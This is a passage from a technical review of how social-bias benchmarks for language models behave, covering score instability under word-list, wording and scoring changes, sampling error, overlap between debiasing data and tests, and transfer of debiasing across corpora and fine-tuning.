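The flower test is a useful check because people reliably find flowers more pleasant than insects, and a language model would be expected to reflect this preference. LPBS barely detects it. For White men and Black women, the two versions of SEAT show associations in opposite directions. A debiasing method that lowered the word-vector score from 1.49 to zero could look very successful on that test but have nothing to reduce on another.

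LPBS uses a different scale from the other tests, but its score also changed a good deal when Husse and Spitz varied only the word lists. They tried a short list of common words, a longer list of all the test words in BERT's vocabulary, and the full list. The score for flowers and insects was 0.41 with the short list, 0.17 with the longer list and 0.09 with the full list. For race, the scores were 0.91, 0.44 and 0.43 in the same order. For gender and career, the short list gave a lower score (0.54) than the two longer ones (both 1.00). When Husse and Spitz kept nouns in the short flower list instead of converting them to adjectives, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.63 and became significant.

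They found no general rule for whether to represent a group with names or with terms such as "woman". For gender, both worked about equally well, but terms are less likely than names to introduce another bias, such as one about ethnicity. For race, bias was easier to detect with names, partly because there are few suitable single-word terms.

Some disagreements in the literature came from coding errors. The original SEAT code for ELMo used character vectors instead of word vectors. When Husse and Spitz corrected this, the effect size for gender and career changed from −0.38 to 1.38. Results across papers became more consistent once they had accounted for such errors, though the differences in the table remained.

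Tests that compare sentence probabilities also depend on the scoring rule. Liu (2024), in *Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models*, scored one BERT model on all 1,508 CrowS-Pairs items in two ways. The original rule, which hides the shared words one at a time, gave 58.75. A later rule, which hides nothing and averages over every word in the sentence, gave 52.92, a difference equivalent to about 88 items. The ranking of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa was the same under both rules.

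### Paraphrased and resampled items

Small changes of wording can also alter the ranking. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, rewrote two tests in ways that should not affect social bias. One was Winogender, in which a model must decide whom a pronoun refers to. In one item, an engineer tells a client that "he would need to make all future payments on time", and the pronoun refers to the client. The bias score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model's answer changes when "he" becomes "she".

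Selvam and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, added clauses such as "who just returned from the beach", or added adjectives to one of the two people. Some of the results were:

| Winogender version | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.83 | 5.83 | 16.66 | 15.41 |
| Synonyms | 7.92 | 7.50 | 17.92 | 15.83 |
| Clause after the second person | 10.33 | 8.00 | 15.00 | 15.75 |
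| Adjective after the occupation | 4.92 | 5.37 | 15.57 | 25.45 |

The large UnifiedQA model appears slightly less biased than the base model on the original items, but much more biased when an adjective follows the occupation ("The engineer, who was cruel, informed the client..."). SpanBERT and the small UnifiedQA model tie on the original items, but SpanBERT scores worse with an extra clause and better with the adjective.

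Some of these changes may not be neutral. The 33 or so adjectives include "beautiful", "gentle", "aggressive" and "strong", which carry gender stereotypes, so part of the large model's increase could be real gender bias that the original items missed. This objection does not apply to the beach clause, which adds distance between the pronoun and the people it might refer to. A model that struggles with distance may then guess differently for "he" and "she".

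The other test, BiasNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor bought a bagel" neither implies nor rules out "The man bought a bagel", so the right answer is always "neutral", and a higher percentage of neutral answers means less measured bias. Selvam and colleagues negated both sentences in each pair ("did not buy"). An older model based on ELMo dropped from 41.64% neutral answers to 13.40%, while a RoBERTa model rose from 15.25% to 20.04%. The ELMo model had looked far less biased and now looked more biased. (The paper's text describes the drop as a reduction in bias, but by its own definition it is an increase.)

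They also rebuilt BiasNLI 100 times, each time with a random tenth of its 164 occupations. Three of the five models had overlapping ranges of scores, so their ranking depended on which 16 or so occupations were drawn. The ranges narrowed when they used a quarter or half of the occupations.

### Why StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs disagree

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are more alike than most tests, since both measure whether a model prefers a stereotypical sentence. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, used the same rule to score 19 models on the gender items of both tests. Fifteen of the models were variants of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT that other researchers had debiased. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.33, which was not statistically significant.

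An expert annotator checked 252 items from StereoSet and 210 from CrowS-Pairs for suspected faults. StereoSet often changes the description and keeps the person the same, as in "Her mother was very nurturing" and "Her mother was very masculine". The annotator turned this example into two pairs that each change only the gender, such as "Her mother was very nurturing" and "Her father was very nurturing". The annotator also removed items that contrasted something other than gender, such as a young and an old grandfather. After these edits, 223 StereoSet items and 187 CrowS-Pairs items remained, and the correlation rose to 0.45.

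The two tests still covered different stereotypes. The annotator sorted the items into four categories from social psychology. Roles and behaviours, such as who washes the dishes, made up 53.5% of the items in CrowS-Pairs but 22.0% in StereoSet. Attitudes and beliefs were the largest category in StereoSet, at 43.5%. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar gave each category equal weight, the correlation rose to 0.67.

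The mix of topics therefore seems to explain part of the disagreement, but the evidence calls for caution. With 19 models, the uncertainty range for a correlation of 0.67 is about 0.3 to 0.86, and it would be wider if it accounted for many of the models being closely related. The mix also can't explain why the tests disagree within a category. The correlation was 0.79 for personality traits, but 0.30 and not significant for roles and behaviours.

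Weighting the categories equally also makes each score less precise. In the edited CrowS-Pairs, 165 of the 187 items belong to the two largest categories. The other 22 items, which cover personality and physical characteristics, count for half of the balanced score. If the items are treated as a random sample, this weighting raises the standard error from 3.7 points to at least 5.7, about the same as for a test of 77 equally weighted items.

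Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) lowered BERT's score on the edited CrowS-Pairs items from 55.98 to 49.46, which looks like complete success, but lowered its StereoSet score only from 62.24 to 61.54. After balancing, CDA still lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 6.5 points but raised the StereoSet score by about one. Two papers that each used only one of these tests would therefore have reached different conclusions about CDA.

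The unbalanced StereoSet change is also tiny in absolute terms. The two percentages match 89 and 88 items out of 143, so it appears to come from a single item. (The paper does not explain why the score covers fewer than the 223 edited items.)

### What a few hundred items can show

With 262 gender items in the original CrowS-Pairs, one item is worth 0.38 points of the stereotype score. If the items are a random sample of all the gender stereotypes that the test could have included, the standard error of a score is

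$$100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the proportion of stereotypical choices and $n$ the number of items. For $p$ near one half and $n = 262$, this is about 3 points. The 105 religion items are worth 0.95 points each, and the standard error is about 5. To bring it down to 1 point, a test would need 2,500 items.

Sampling error puts wide ranges around the scores from Xie and Lukasiewicz's comparison of debiasing corpora for GPT-2:

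| Model | Score | Stereotypical choices out of 262 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased on Wikipedia sentences | 51.15 | 134 | 45.1 to 57.2 |
| Original GPT-2 | 56.87 | 149 | 50.9 to 62.9 |
| Debiased on Wikipedia blocks | 59.92 | 157 | 54.0 to 65.9 |

A model with no preference would make about 131 stereotypical choices, give or take 8. The original GPT-2 is therefore barely distinguishable from an unbiased model on this test, which leaves little room to show an improvement.

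Small changes in the religion score mean even less. GPT-2's score fell from 62.86 to 58.29 under prompt tuning, a change of about five items.

These calculations probably understate the uncertainty, because the items are not independent. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found sentences in StereoSet that repeated the same structure several times, and a model that gets one of them wrong will tend to get the others wrong too. Sampling error matters because nearly all papers report the score as evidence about gender bias in general. It could be ignored only by someone interested in just these 262 sentences.

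#### Comparing two models on the same items

The overlapping ranges in the table don't show whether debiasing changed GPT-2. Both models answered the same 262 items, and some items are more likely than others to get a stereotypical answer, whichever model is tested. Comparing the scores as if the models had answered separate samples of items counts that variation as noise.

A paired test, such as McNemar's test, avoids this by looking only at the items on which the two models differ. Let $b$ be the number of items that went from the stereotypical choice to the other one after debiasing, and $c$ the number that went the opposite way. If debiasing had no systematic effect, each changed item would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. For reasonably large counts,

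$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

then has roughly a standard normal distribution. The published scores of 149 and 134 reveal only that $b - c = 15$. The strength of the evidence depends on how many items changed in total:

| Items changed | $b$ | $c$ | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| 45 | 30 | 15 | 0.04 |
| 131 | 73 | 58 | 0.22 |

If all 15 changes went in the same direction, the reduction is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If half the items changed, the same 5.7-point drop is weak evidence, because one would expect about that many changes (131) between two unrelated models with these scores. A reader who has only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart.

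The two debiased models' scores differ by 23 items. Even if the models were as different as two unrelated models, the $p$-value for that difference would be around 0.05, and for two versions of GPT-2 it is probably much lower. The claim that sentences and blocks gave different results is therefore better supported than the claim that either one changed the original GPT-2.

#### Variation between training runs

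A paired test compares two particular models, so it doesn't show that the debiasing method would produce the same result if someone ran it again. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a different random seed gives a slightly different model.

The scores from Xie and Lukasiewicz's five runs on Wikipedia sentences have a standard deviation of 1.13 points, equivalent to about three test items, so their average has a standard error of about 0.5 points. With only five runs, this standard deviation is a rough estimate, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 3.2 points.

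More runs can't make up for a short test. If 45 items change between the original and the debiased model, the standard error of the difference from the choice of items is about 2.6 points. Adding the 0.5 points from the training runs hardly changes this, since independent errors combine as

$$\sqrt{2.6^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 2.6.$$

Averaging a hundred runs on the same 262 sentences would give a very precise score, but it would not show how much that score depends on the choice of sentences. Many papers report a standard deviation over seeds beside the score, and a small one can therefore make a result look more certain than it is. Conversely, a paired test on a single run may look convincing even when another seed would have given a different result.

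### What short word lists can support

Vector-based tests use far fewer words than CrowS-Pairs has sentences. The gender and career test in Husse and Spitz's comparison has eight words for each group. If someone splits 16 words at random into two groups of eight, the WEAT or SEAT effect size will vary with a standard deviation of about 0.5, even though there is no real difference between the groups. Roughly one split in 20 gives an effect size above 1 or below −1.

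Researchers often average the absolute values of several effect sizes, as Meade and colleagues did. For random groups of eight words, that average is about 0.4, so a test of this size would score well above the nominal ideal of zero by chance. Placing each word in several templates does little to help, because it adds sentences but not words.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, make a related criticism of tests for static word vectors. They simulated data with no bias and found that the usual methods easily produced results similar to the published ones. The tests they examined use 13 to 100 group words and 11 to 25 stereotype words.

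One religion test has 15 group words, such as "rabbi" and "mosque", and 11 stereotype words, such as "greedy" and "violent", for 165 distances in all. The test averages the distances from each group word to each set of stereotypes, then treats each average as a single observation. Averages vary less than the distances that went into them, so the significance calculation makes the result look more certain than the raw data would. In the original study, one debiasing method raised the average distance from 0.859 to 0.934, with a reported $p$-value of 0.0000003.

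It is also unclear what that increase means. A distance of 1 counts as no bias on this test, but the original study had no neutral words for comparison, and ordinary words may also be less than 1 away from words about religion. The average also mixes stereotypes of different groups, so the distance from "muslim" to a stereotype about Jews counts as much as the distance to one about Muslims. A method could improve the score by moving religious words away from adjectives in general.

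Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak fit a Bayesian model to the individual distances between word vectors. The model estimates how close each group word is to stereotypes of its own group, to stereotypes of other groups, and to two control lists, one of neutral words and one of ordinary words about people. It also gives a range of plausible values for each estimate. On three sets of word vectors, these ranges were fairly wide, and the average differences between the kinds of words were not very large. Short word lists therefore often can't support a claim that a given set of vectors is biased, and a small change after debiasing is even harder to interpret.

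## When the debiasing data and the bias test share words or sentences

A bias test with thousands of items would give a precise score, but the score could still mislead if the debiasing method had already worked with the test's own words or sentences. Three kinds of overlap can cause this, and one study can have all of them:

- The attribute list and the test contain the same attribute words. A method could then remove the measured bias for "he" and "she" and leave it in place for words that are in neither the list nor the test.
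- The debiasing data and the test have the same sentence format. A method fitted to short templates such as "This is ___" may change how the model represents short templates and have little effect on a long story.
- The debiasing data and the test contain items from the same dataset. A model can learn that "determined" belongs in "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" and still describe girls as soft everywhere else.

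### The same attribute words

The SEAT religion tests that Meade and colleagues ran use 18 terms to represent Christians, Muslims and Jews. Fourteen of them are also on the list of six triples they used for debiasing. The other four are "cross", "star and crescent", "star of david" and "koran", which the debiasing list spells "quran". Each test mixes listed and unlisted terms, so its score can't show whether a method worked as well on the unlisted terms as on the listed ones.

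The conceptor study has a clearer case. Yifei and colleagues took all 22 words on their "pronoun list" from two of the older word association tests on which SEAT is built. Those two tests cover mathematics, science and the arts. SEAT also has versions of both that use first names, which the pronoun list lacks. If shared words gave an advantage, the pronoun list should do best on the versions that use its own words. With BERT and the Brown Corpus, the effect sizes were:

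| Attribute list | Mathematics and arts, gender words | Science and arts, gender words | Mathematics and arts, first names | Science and arts, first names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | −0.124 | 0.783 | 0.937 | 0.858 |
| Pronouns (22 words) | −0.331 | 0.783 | 0.471 | 0.621 |
| Extended (388 words) | −0.406 | 0.606 | 0.240 | 0.449 |
| Names (7,578 words) | −0.258 | 0.585 | 0.187 | 0.659 |

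Instead, the pronoun list improved both tests with first names, but with gender words it left the science test unchanged and moved the mathematics test further from zero. The extended list also overlaps with the tests, since its published sample includes "daughter", "girl" and "uncle", but the tests' 22 gender words can make up at most 6% of the list.

A likely reason is that a conceptor may mostly shrink what "he" and "she" have in common. Shared words should matter more for SentenceDebias, which uses only the differences within pairs. Overlap may also help in other models, since the pronoun list had the worst SEAT average of the five lists on BERT but the best on GPT-2. For static vectors, Karve and colleagues concluded that longer lists worked better.

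### The same sentence format

To isolate the effect of format, a researcher could debias one copy of a model with templates and another with natural sentences containing the same words, then test both copies on both kinds of sentence. Liang and colleagues compared debiasing with templates and with natural sentences, but tested both only on SEAT's templates. Debiasing with natural sentences still worked better, so matching the test's format didn't guarantee the best result.

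*Open-DeBias* (2025) trains its debiasing method on multiple-choice questions and tests it on other formats. On StereoSet, the stereotype score fell from 56 to 55 after debiasing, and the language modelling score fell from 70 to 69. On CrowS-Pairs, scores moved closer to 50 in every social category. Both tests compare the probabilities of sentences, so the change of format alone can't explain why the StereoSet stereotype score hardly moved.

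### Items from the same dataset

Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, kept their method fixed and replaced the dataset. They train two small language models, an "expert" on anti-stereotypical sentences and an "anti-expert" on stereotypical ones. The target model's own parameters stay as they are, but its probability $P(w)$ for each next word $w$ changes to

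$$\tilde{P}(w) \propto P(w)\left(\frac{P^{+}(w)}{P^{-}(w)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $P^{+}$ comes from the expert, $P^{-}$ from the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ is 1 in the reported experiments.

They first used RedditBias, which supplies 505 stereotypical and 505 anti-stereotypical sentences about gender, based on Reddit threads. They then used StereoSet, training the anti-expert on "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the expert on the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". Suppose the target model gives "soft" a probability of 6% and "determined" 3%. If the expert gives "soft" half the probability that the anti-expert does, and "determined" twice the probability, multiplying the target model's probabilities by these ratios gives 3% and 6%. The anti-stereotype is now more probable than the stereotype, and StereoSet scores this comparison.

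The results for gender on the small version of GPT-2 were:

| Measure | Original | RedditBias | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet stereotype score (ideal 50) | 62.67 | 58.07 | 46.64 |
| Difference in next-word probabilities (ideal 0) | 15.88 | 14.41 | 13.44 |
| Difference in how favourably the model's text portrays each group (ideal 0) | 0.56 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| Difference in toxicity of the model's text (ideal 0) | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
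| Language modelling score (ideal 100) | 93.28 | 92.53 | 92.82 |

Tong and colleagues describe the average stereotype score with StereoSet as three times closer to 50, but in their table the distance from 50 shrinks from 8.07 to 3.36, a factor of 2.4. Without the trained expert, the distance shrinks from 13.57 to 0.97.

Training on StereoSet had little advantage on the other bias measures, which don't use StereoSet's items. It gave a somewhat smaller difference in next-word probabilities but didn't improve on the original model in portrayal or toxicity. For this reason, Tong and colleagues warn about over-fitting to a particular dataset. They don't report setting aside any StereoSet items, so the test may have included sentences they had used to train the experts. Each figure also comes from a single run.

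They point out another way in which such training can fail to reduce bias. If the anti-expert learns "The woman works as a nurse" and the expert learns "The woman works as a doctor", training may simply make "nurse" less likely overall. Suppose "nurse" is ten times as likely after a prompt about a woman as after one about a man. Halving both probabilities leaves the ratio at ten, but the model may now choose "doctor" on the test item about the woman.

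#### Training on one split and testing on another

If researchers train a model on one part of StereoSet and test it on another, the model can't score well just by memorising the test items, but it can still learn patterns that both parts share. For example, if the crowdworkers tended to choose rarer words for anti-stereotypes, a model could improve its score by giving rarer words higher probability.

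In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained on StereoSet's test split (12,562 samples) and tested on its development split (4,232 samples). Their method, BiasUnlearn, lowers the probability of stereotypical sentences, trains the model on anti-stereotypical ones, and penalises changes on unrelated text. If the stereotype score for one kind of bias falls below 50 during training, the method swaps the two sets of sentences for that kind of bias.

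As a comparison, they fine-tuned the same models directly on StereoSet's anti-stereotypical sentences. (They call this CDA, but it swaps no attribute words.) The stereotype scores for Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, were:

| Version of Mistral-7B | StereoSet gender | StereoSet race | StereoSet religion | CrowS-Pairs gender | CrowS-Pairs race | CrowS-Pairs religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.83 | 66.31 | 57.24 | 62.98 | 54.72 | 69.52 |
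| Fine-tuned on anti-stereotypes | 51.98 | 47.22 | 45.41 | 58.78 | 54.09 | 71.43 |
| BiasUnlearn | 51.40 | 50.67 | 51.49 | 51.15 | 47.17 | 51.43 |

Direct fine-tuning removed almost all of the measured gender bias on unseen StereoSet items but only about a third of it on CrowS-Pairs. On race, it lowered the StereoSet score by 19 points and the CrowS-Pairs score by less than one. It also raised the language modelling score on StereoSet, which Liu and colleagues interpret as over-fitting, because the training shouldn't have made the model better at language in general. On Llama-3-8B, by contrast, the same fine-tuning lowered the gender score more on CrowS-Pairs (from 60.31 to 40.08) than on StereoSet (from 75.29 to 69.05).

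BiasUnlearn looks much better on CrowS-Pairs, but the results on the two tests come from different checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). Liu and colleagues say they chose different checkpoints because the tests' content differs. The table therefore doesn't show that a single debiased version of Mistral does well on both tests.

They used the StereoSet checkpoint for their other tests too. In one test, the model continues a text and GPT-4 judges whether the continuation is biased. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B, the share of biased continuations fell from 50% to 25% for gender, from 42% to 26% for race and from 52% to 30% for religion. In a conversation test from the same collection, the share fell from 21% to 13% for race, but only from 22% to 21% for gender. On a set of longer dialogues, excluding replies in which the model refused to answer, it fell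 from 68% to 45% for gender, from 56% to 32% for race and from 58% to 28% for religion.

Memorised StereoSet items can't explain these reductions, because the tests use different sentences and a different format. The reductions are the best evidence here that training on a bias dataset can change what a model writes elsewhere. It is less certain how much of the change comes from the debiasing, because Liu and colleagues don't report results on these tests for a model given the same amount of ordinary training.

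#### BiasEdit and its synonym test

*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also trained on StereoSet's test split and tested on its development split, as did *BiasGym*. BiasEdit uses small "editor" networks. Given a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical sentence, an editor changes a few of the language model's layers in a way that should make the two sentences equally likely.

The split offers less protection here than it seems to, because during the test the editors receive batches of test sentences and compute their changes to the model from them. The gender score of Llama-3-8B fell from 72.25 to 49.18, which shows that the editors can balance sentence pairs they receive, but not that the edited model would treat new pairs evenly.

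Xu and colleagues therefore also tried different wording. They replaced the target words in the test sentences, such as "soft" and "determined", with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. The stereotype scores before and after editing were:

| Model | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 52.53 → 52.53 | 53.71 → 48.53 | 64.30 → 55.82 |
| Gemma-2B | 51.79 → 51.84 | 54.39 → 50.29 | 58.89 → 54.76 |
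| Mistral-7B | 48.20 → 58.17 | 52.92 → 49.46 | 53.54 → 58.17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.37 → 49.19 | 58.79 → 53.51 | 58.17 → 51.14 |

Eight of the 12 scores moved closer to 50, one stayed the same and three moved away. Gemma's change for gender is negligible, and Mistral's for religion amounts to about four of the 77 test items. Mistral's change for gender is more serious because it corresponds to about 25 of 253 items and turned a nearly balanced score into a clear preference for stereotypes.

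The synonyms also removed most of the measured gender bias before any editing. The four models scored between 65.58 and 72.25 for gender on the original wording, but between 45.37 and 52.53 with synonyms. Either the original scores depended heavily on particular words, or many of the synonyms didn't fit their sentences. Either way, the synonym test leaves little measured gender bias for the editors to reduce.

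The Llama results after editing also need checking. All three are within 0.01 of Llama's scores on the original wording, which is unlikely for different sentences and suggests a copying error. Without Llama, five of nine scores improved.

### When overlap is acceptable

Overlap can be reasonable when the debiasing data and the test both match how the model will be used. Tong and colleagues argue that a developer who knows this use can choose debiasing data to suit it. For a system that writes job advertisements, sentences about gender and occupations make sense, and it matters little if the system still has stereotypes about sport. The test should then cover gender and occupations too.

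This justifies using the same subject and format in the debiasing data and the bias test, but not the same items. The developer still needs to test on advertisements not used for debiasing, and the result supports a claim about job advertisements only.

### Held-out word lists and datasets

A held-out word list contains attribute words that the debiasing method never received. If a method that used he/she and king/queen also reduces the measured bias for grandfather/grandmother, it has changed something the listed and held-out words share. Some words are harder to debias than others, so a fair comparison of listed and held-out words would split the list at random, debias with each half in turn, and score every word both when it was listed and when it was held out.

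INLP and hard debiasing, an older projection method, both need long word lists. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) describes removing from these lists every word used in WEAT and in one set of test sentences. The lists still overlapped with another test, which used 59 words for each gender, because removing those words as well would have left the methods with too few.

Dev, Li and colleagues (2020), in *OSCaR*, largely avoid this overlap by finding the gender direction from "he" and "she" alone, which leaves words such as "matriarch" and "gentleman" free for testing. They also report that hard debiasing, which gives listed word pairs special treatment, has trouble with words outside those pairs, such as first names.

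A researcher can also test the words that debiasing is supposed to make neutral. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) removed gendered words such as "mother" and "queen" from the vocabulary before measuring the remaining bias. They did this to exclude words that are gendered by definition, but it also kept the attribute words out of the measurement. They concluded that the two methods they examined mostly hid the bias in static word vectors rather than removing it.

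Putting held-out words into the old templates doesn't test whether the improvement depends on the templates' format. A held-out dataset, written by other people in another format, is a broader check. If the score improves there too, memorised items or quirks of the first dataset can't easily explain the improvement. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the two datasets may cover different stereotypes, as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs do. The dataset is held out only if the researcher chooses the checkpoint and all other settings before looking at the new scores.

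## Whether a reduction found on one corpus holds on other corpora and tasks

The claim that a bias reduction carries over to other data can mean three things. Suppose CDA on Wikipedia lowers a model's stereotype score by five points.

- If someone repeats the method on a second corpus, such as Reddit, does the score fall by about five points again?
- Does the model debiased on Wikipedia also show less bias on other kinds of text, such as news articles?
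- If someone trains the debiased model further on a new dataset, for example to detect hate speech, does it stay less biased than an ordinary model with the same training?

A bias reduction that holds across corpora may not hold across tasks. For example, a method could work equally well on every corpus but lose its effect as soon as someone trains the model further.

### Repeating the method on a second corpus

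Results for BERT and GPT-2 show fairly clearly that the bias reduction often changes with the training corpus. With the same method and attribute list, changing the corpus moved GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score by almost nine points and shrank BERT's SEAT reduction from large to negligible.

The evidence on newer models is less direct. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differ only in their pre-training data. For some models, the developers had kept only the top tenth of documents as ranked by an automatic quality classifier. This filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.85 on another. The filter isn't meant to reduce bias, but a debiasing method that edits the corpus could be just as inconsistent across corpora.

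Some of this may be chance. Yahia and colleagues scored ten copies of a smaller model that differ only in their random seed, and found a standard deviation of 1.21 in the CrowS-Pairs scores. If the larger models vary as much, a change of seed alone could easily produce the fall of 1.85, but the gap of 5.55 points between the filter's two effects is about 2.3 times the standard deviation expected for such a gap.

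### Testing a debiased model on other kinds of text

The December 2025 pipeline in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* removes stereotyped sentences from a corpus and then swaps attribute words. To test whether a model trained on the result is less biased on other text, its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They made one version of the training text with plain word swapping and the other with the pipeline's more careful swapping.

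They compared these models with the original ones and with copies fine-tuned on a similar amount of unaltered text about men and women. Four of the bias tests are standard: CrowS-Pairs, RedditBias, HONEST (which looks for hurtful completions) and the question-answering test BBQ. The developers added a fifth, in which the model completes sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." for ten stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male occupations. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are below, with the occupation scores converted to percentages.

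| Llama 3.1 8B | RedditBias (ideal 0) | HONEST (lower is better) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | BBQ (ideal 0) | Male words, "male" jobs (ideal 50%) | Female words, "female" jobs (ideal 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4.75 | 0.147 | 64.06 | 0.112 | 79% | 71% |
| Unaltered text | −1.16 | 0.124 | 60.31 | 0.016 | 80% | 60% |
| Plain swapping | −1.41 | 0.117 | 63.12 | 0.056 | 36% | 85% |
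| Careful swapping | −1.55 | 0.121 | 62.50 | 0.077 | 53% | 74% |

Llama scored as less biased on all four standard tests after fine-tuning on carefully swapped text than it did originally. But fine-tuning on unaltered text did better than careful swapping on three of the four, although the difference on CrowS-Pairs is only about seven items out of 320. Across the three models and four tests, careful swapping did better than the original model in nine of 12 comparisons, but better than unaltered text in only four. Most of the apparent debiasing therefore came from the fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning also lowered this Llama's score on a general reasoning test from 60.0% to 53.6%, so some of the lower bias scores may reflect a weaker model.

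The swapping did affect results on the occupation test, where it corrected the stereotype for "male" jobs but strengthened the one for "female" jobs. The share of male completions for "male" jobs fell from 80% with unaltered text to 53% with careful swapping, while the share of female completions for "female" jobs rose from 60% to 74%. The pipeline adds copies only for the underrepresented group, which here is women, so the model learned to write about women more often everywhere.

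### Debiasing a model before someone else fine-tunes it

Many developers fine-tune a public model for their own tasks. Debiasing the model once, before they fine-tune it, would save work if the reduction in bias lasted through fine-tuning. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, using RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT.

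Their procedure has two stages. In the upstream stage, they train RoBERTa on a classification task while reducing its bias on that task. They then discard the final layer, which makes the classifications, and keep the encoder, which turns text into vectors. In the downstream stage, they add a new final layer and fine-tune the whole model on other data without debiasing.

They reduced bias upstream in two ways. Explanation regularisation uses a list of words that shouldn't decide the classification, such as 25 group names like "muslim". If $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $\phi(w, x)$ is how much the model's prediction for text $x$ changes when word $w$ is removed, training minimises

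$$\ell + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w, x)^2,$$

where the sum covers the listed words in $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial debiasing instead trains a second classifier to detect, say, a person's gender from the encoder's vectors, and trains the encoder to make it fail.

The experiments cover three kinds of bias, with two datasets for each:

- Hate speech detectors tend to flag harmless sentences that name a group, such as "I am a Muslim". The training data are posts from the social network Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The main bias measure uses 77,000 template sentences and adds up how far the false-alarm rate for each group name is from the overall rate.
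- Toxicity detectors tend to flag harmless tweets in African American English. The training data are two tweet collections, FDCL and DWMW. The measure is the percentage of 20,000 other tweets in that dialect that the model accepts as normal.
- Models that work with occupations tend to rely on gender. One dataset, BiasBios, has biographies from which the model predicts a person's job, and the measure is the gap between men and women in how often it recognises the right job. The other, OntoNotes, trains the model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and the measure is the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences in WinoBias.

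Jin and colleagues also ran the upstream stage without debiasing. This control separates the effect of debiasing from that of seeing more data. For the first four rows below, they split one dataset in half and used one half for each stage. For the last four, they used a different dataset for each stage.

| Upstream → downstream data | Measure | No upstream stage | Upstream, no debiasing | Upstream, debiased |
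|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → Gab | False-alarm gaps (ideal 0) | 21.50 | 17.67 | 10.02 |
| Stormfront → Stormfront | False-alarm gaps (ideal 0) | 10.99 | 11.58 | 7.51 |
| FDCL → FDCL | Dialect tweets accepted (ideal 100) | 73.57 | 70.35 | 71.11 |
| BiasBios → BiasBios | Gender gap (ideal 0) | 13.83 | 12.59 | 11.99 |
| Stormfront → Gab | False-alarm gaps (ideal 0) | 20.01 | 14.00 | 12.23 |
| Gab → Stormfront | False-alarm gaps (ideal 0) | 11.51 | 8.26 | 6.86 |
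| FDCL → DWMW | Dialect tweets accepted (ideal 100) | 78.77 | 78.98 | 81.24 |
| BiasBios → OntoNotes | WinoBias gap (ideal 0) | 8.04 | 10.54 | 9.27 |

In every row, the model trained from the debiased encoder was less biased than the model trained from an encoder with the same upstream training but no debiasing. At least part of the reduction therefore persisted after further training, even on a different dataset.

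The surviving effect varies a good deal in size and is largest when both halves of the data come from Gab. In transfers between Gab and Stormfront, the extra data accounted for most of the improvement over having no upstream stage, about 77% with Gab as the downstream dataset and 70% with Stormfront. The remaining improvement, from debiasing, is small compared with the variation between runs. A second measure gives clearer evidence for Stormfront. On *New York Times* sentences that name a group, the model correctly passed 81.2% after debiased upstream training and 77.0% after ordinary upstream training, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points for each.

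On OntoNotes, training on biographies first made WinoBias scores worse, and debiasing reversed only part of the decline, so a developer would have done better to fine-tune RoBERTa directly. On FDCL, too, the debiased encoder did worse than a model with no upstream stage.

Debiasing during the downstream stage usually works better than reusing an encoder debiased on another corpus. On Gab, explanation regularisation reduced the false-alarm gaps to 4.20, compared with 12.23 for the encoder debiased on Stormfront. DWMW is an exception, because debiasing directly on it lowered the share of accepted dialect tweets to 77.5% or less, while the encoder debiased on FDCL raised it to 81.2%.

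The *Times* sentences, templates and dialect tweets come from outside the training data, so these experiments also bear on whether a reduction holds on new text. Explanation regularisation on Gab alone raised the share of *Times* sentences correctly passed from 72% to 81%, and on Stormfront from 73% to 84%. It made no improvement with only half of the Stormfront data.

#### Several biases in one model

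A debiased public model would be more useful if it reduced several biases at once, so Jin and colleagues trained one encoder on two or three datasets together, reducing the relevant bias in each.

Debiasing on Gab and FDCL together in the upstream stage reduced the false-alarm gaps after fine-tuning on Stormfront to 8.40, compared with 11.04 for the same training without debiasing. When Stormfront replaced Gab in the upstream stage and the model was fine-tuned on Gab, debiasing made little difference, with gaps of 12.29 with it and 12.43 without it. Using adversarial debiasing for the dialect bias raised the gaps to 21.25, which is worse than having no upstream stage, so reducing one bias can interfere with reducing another.

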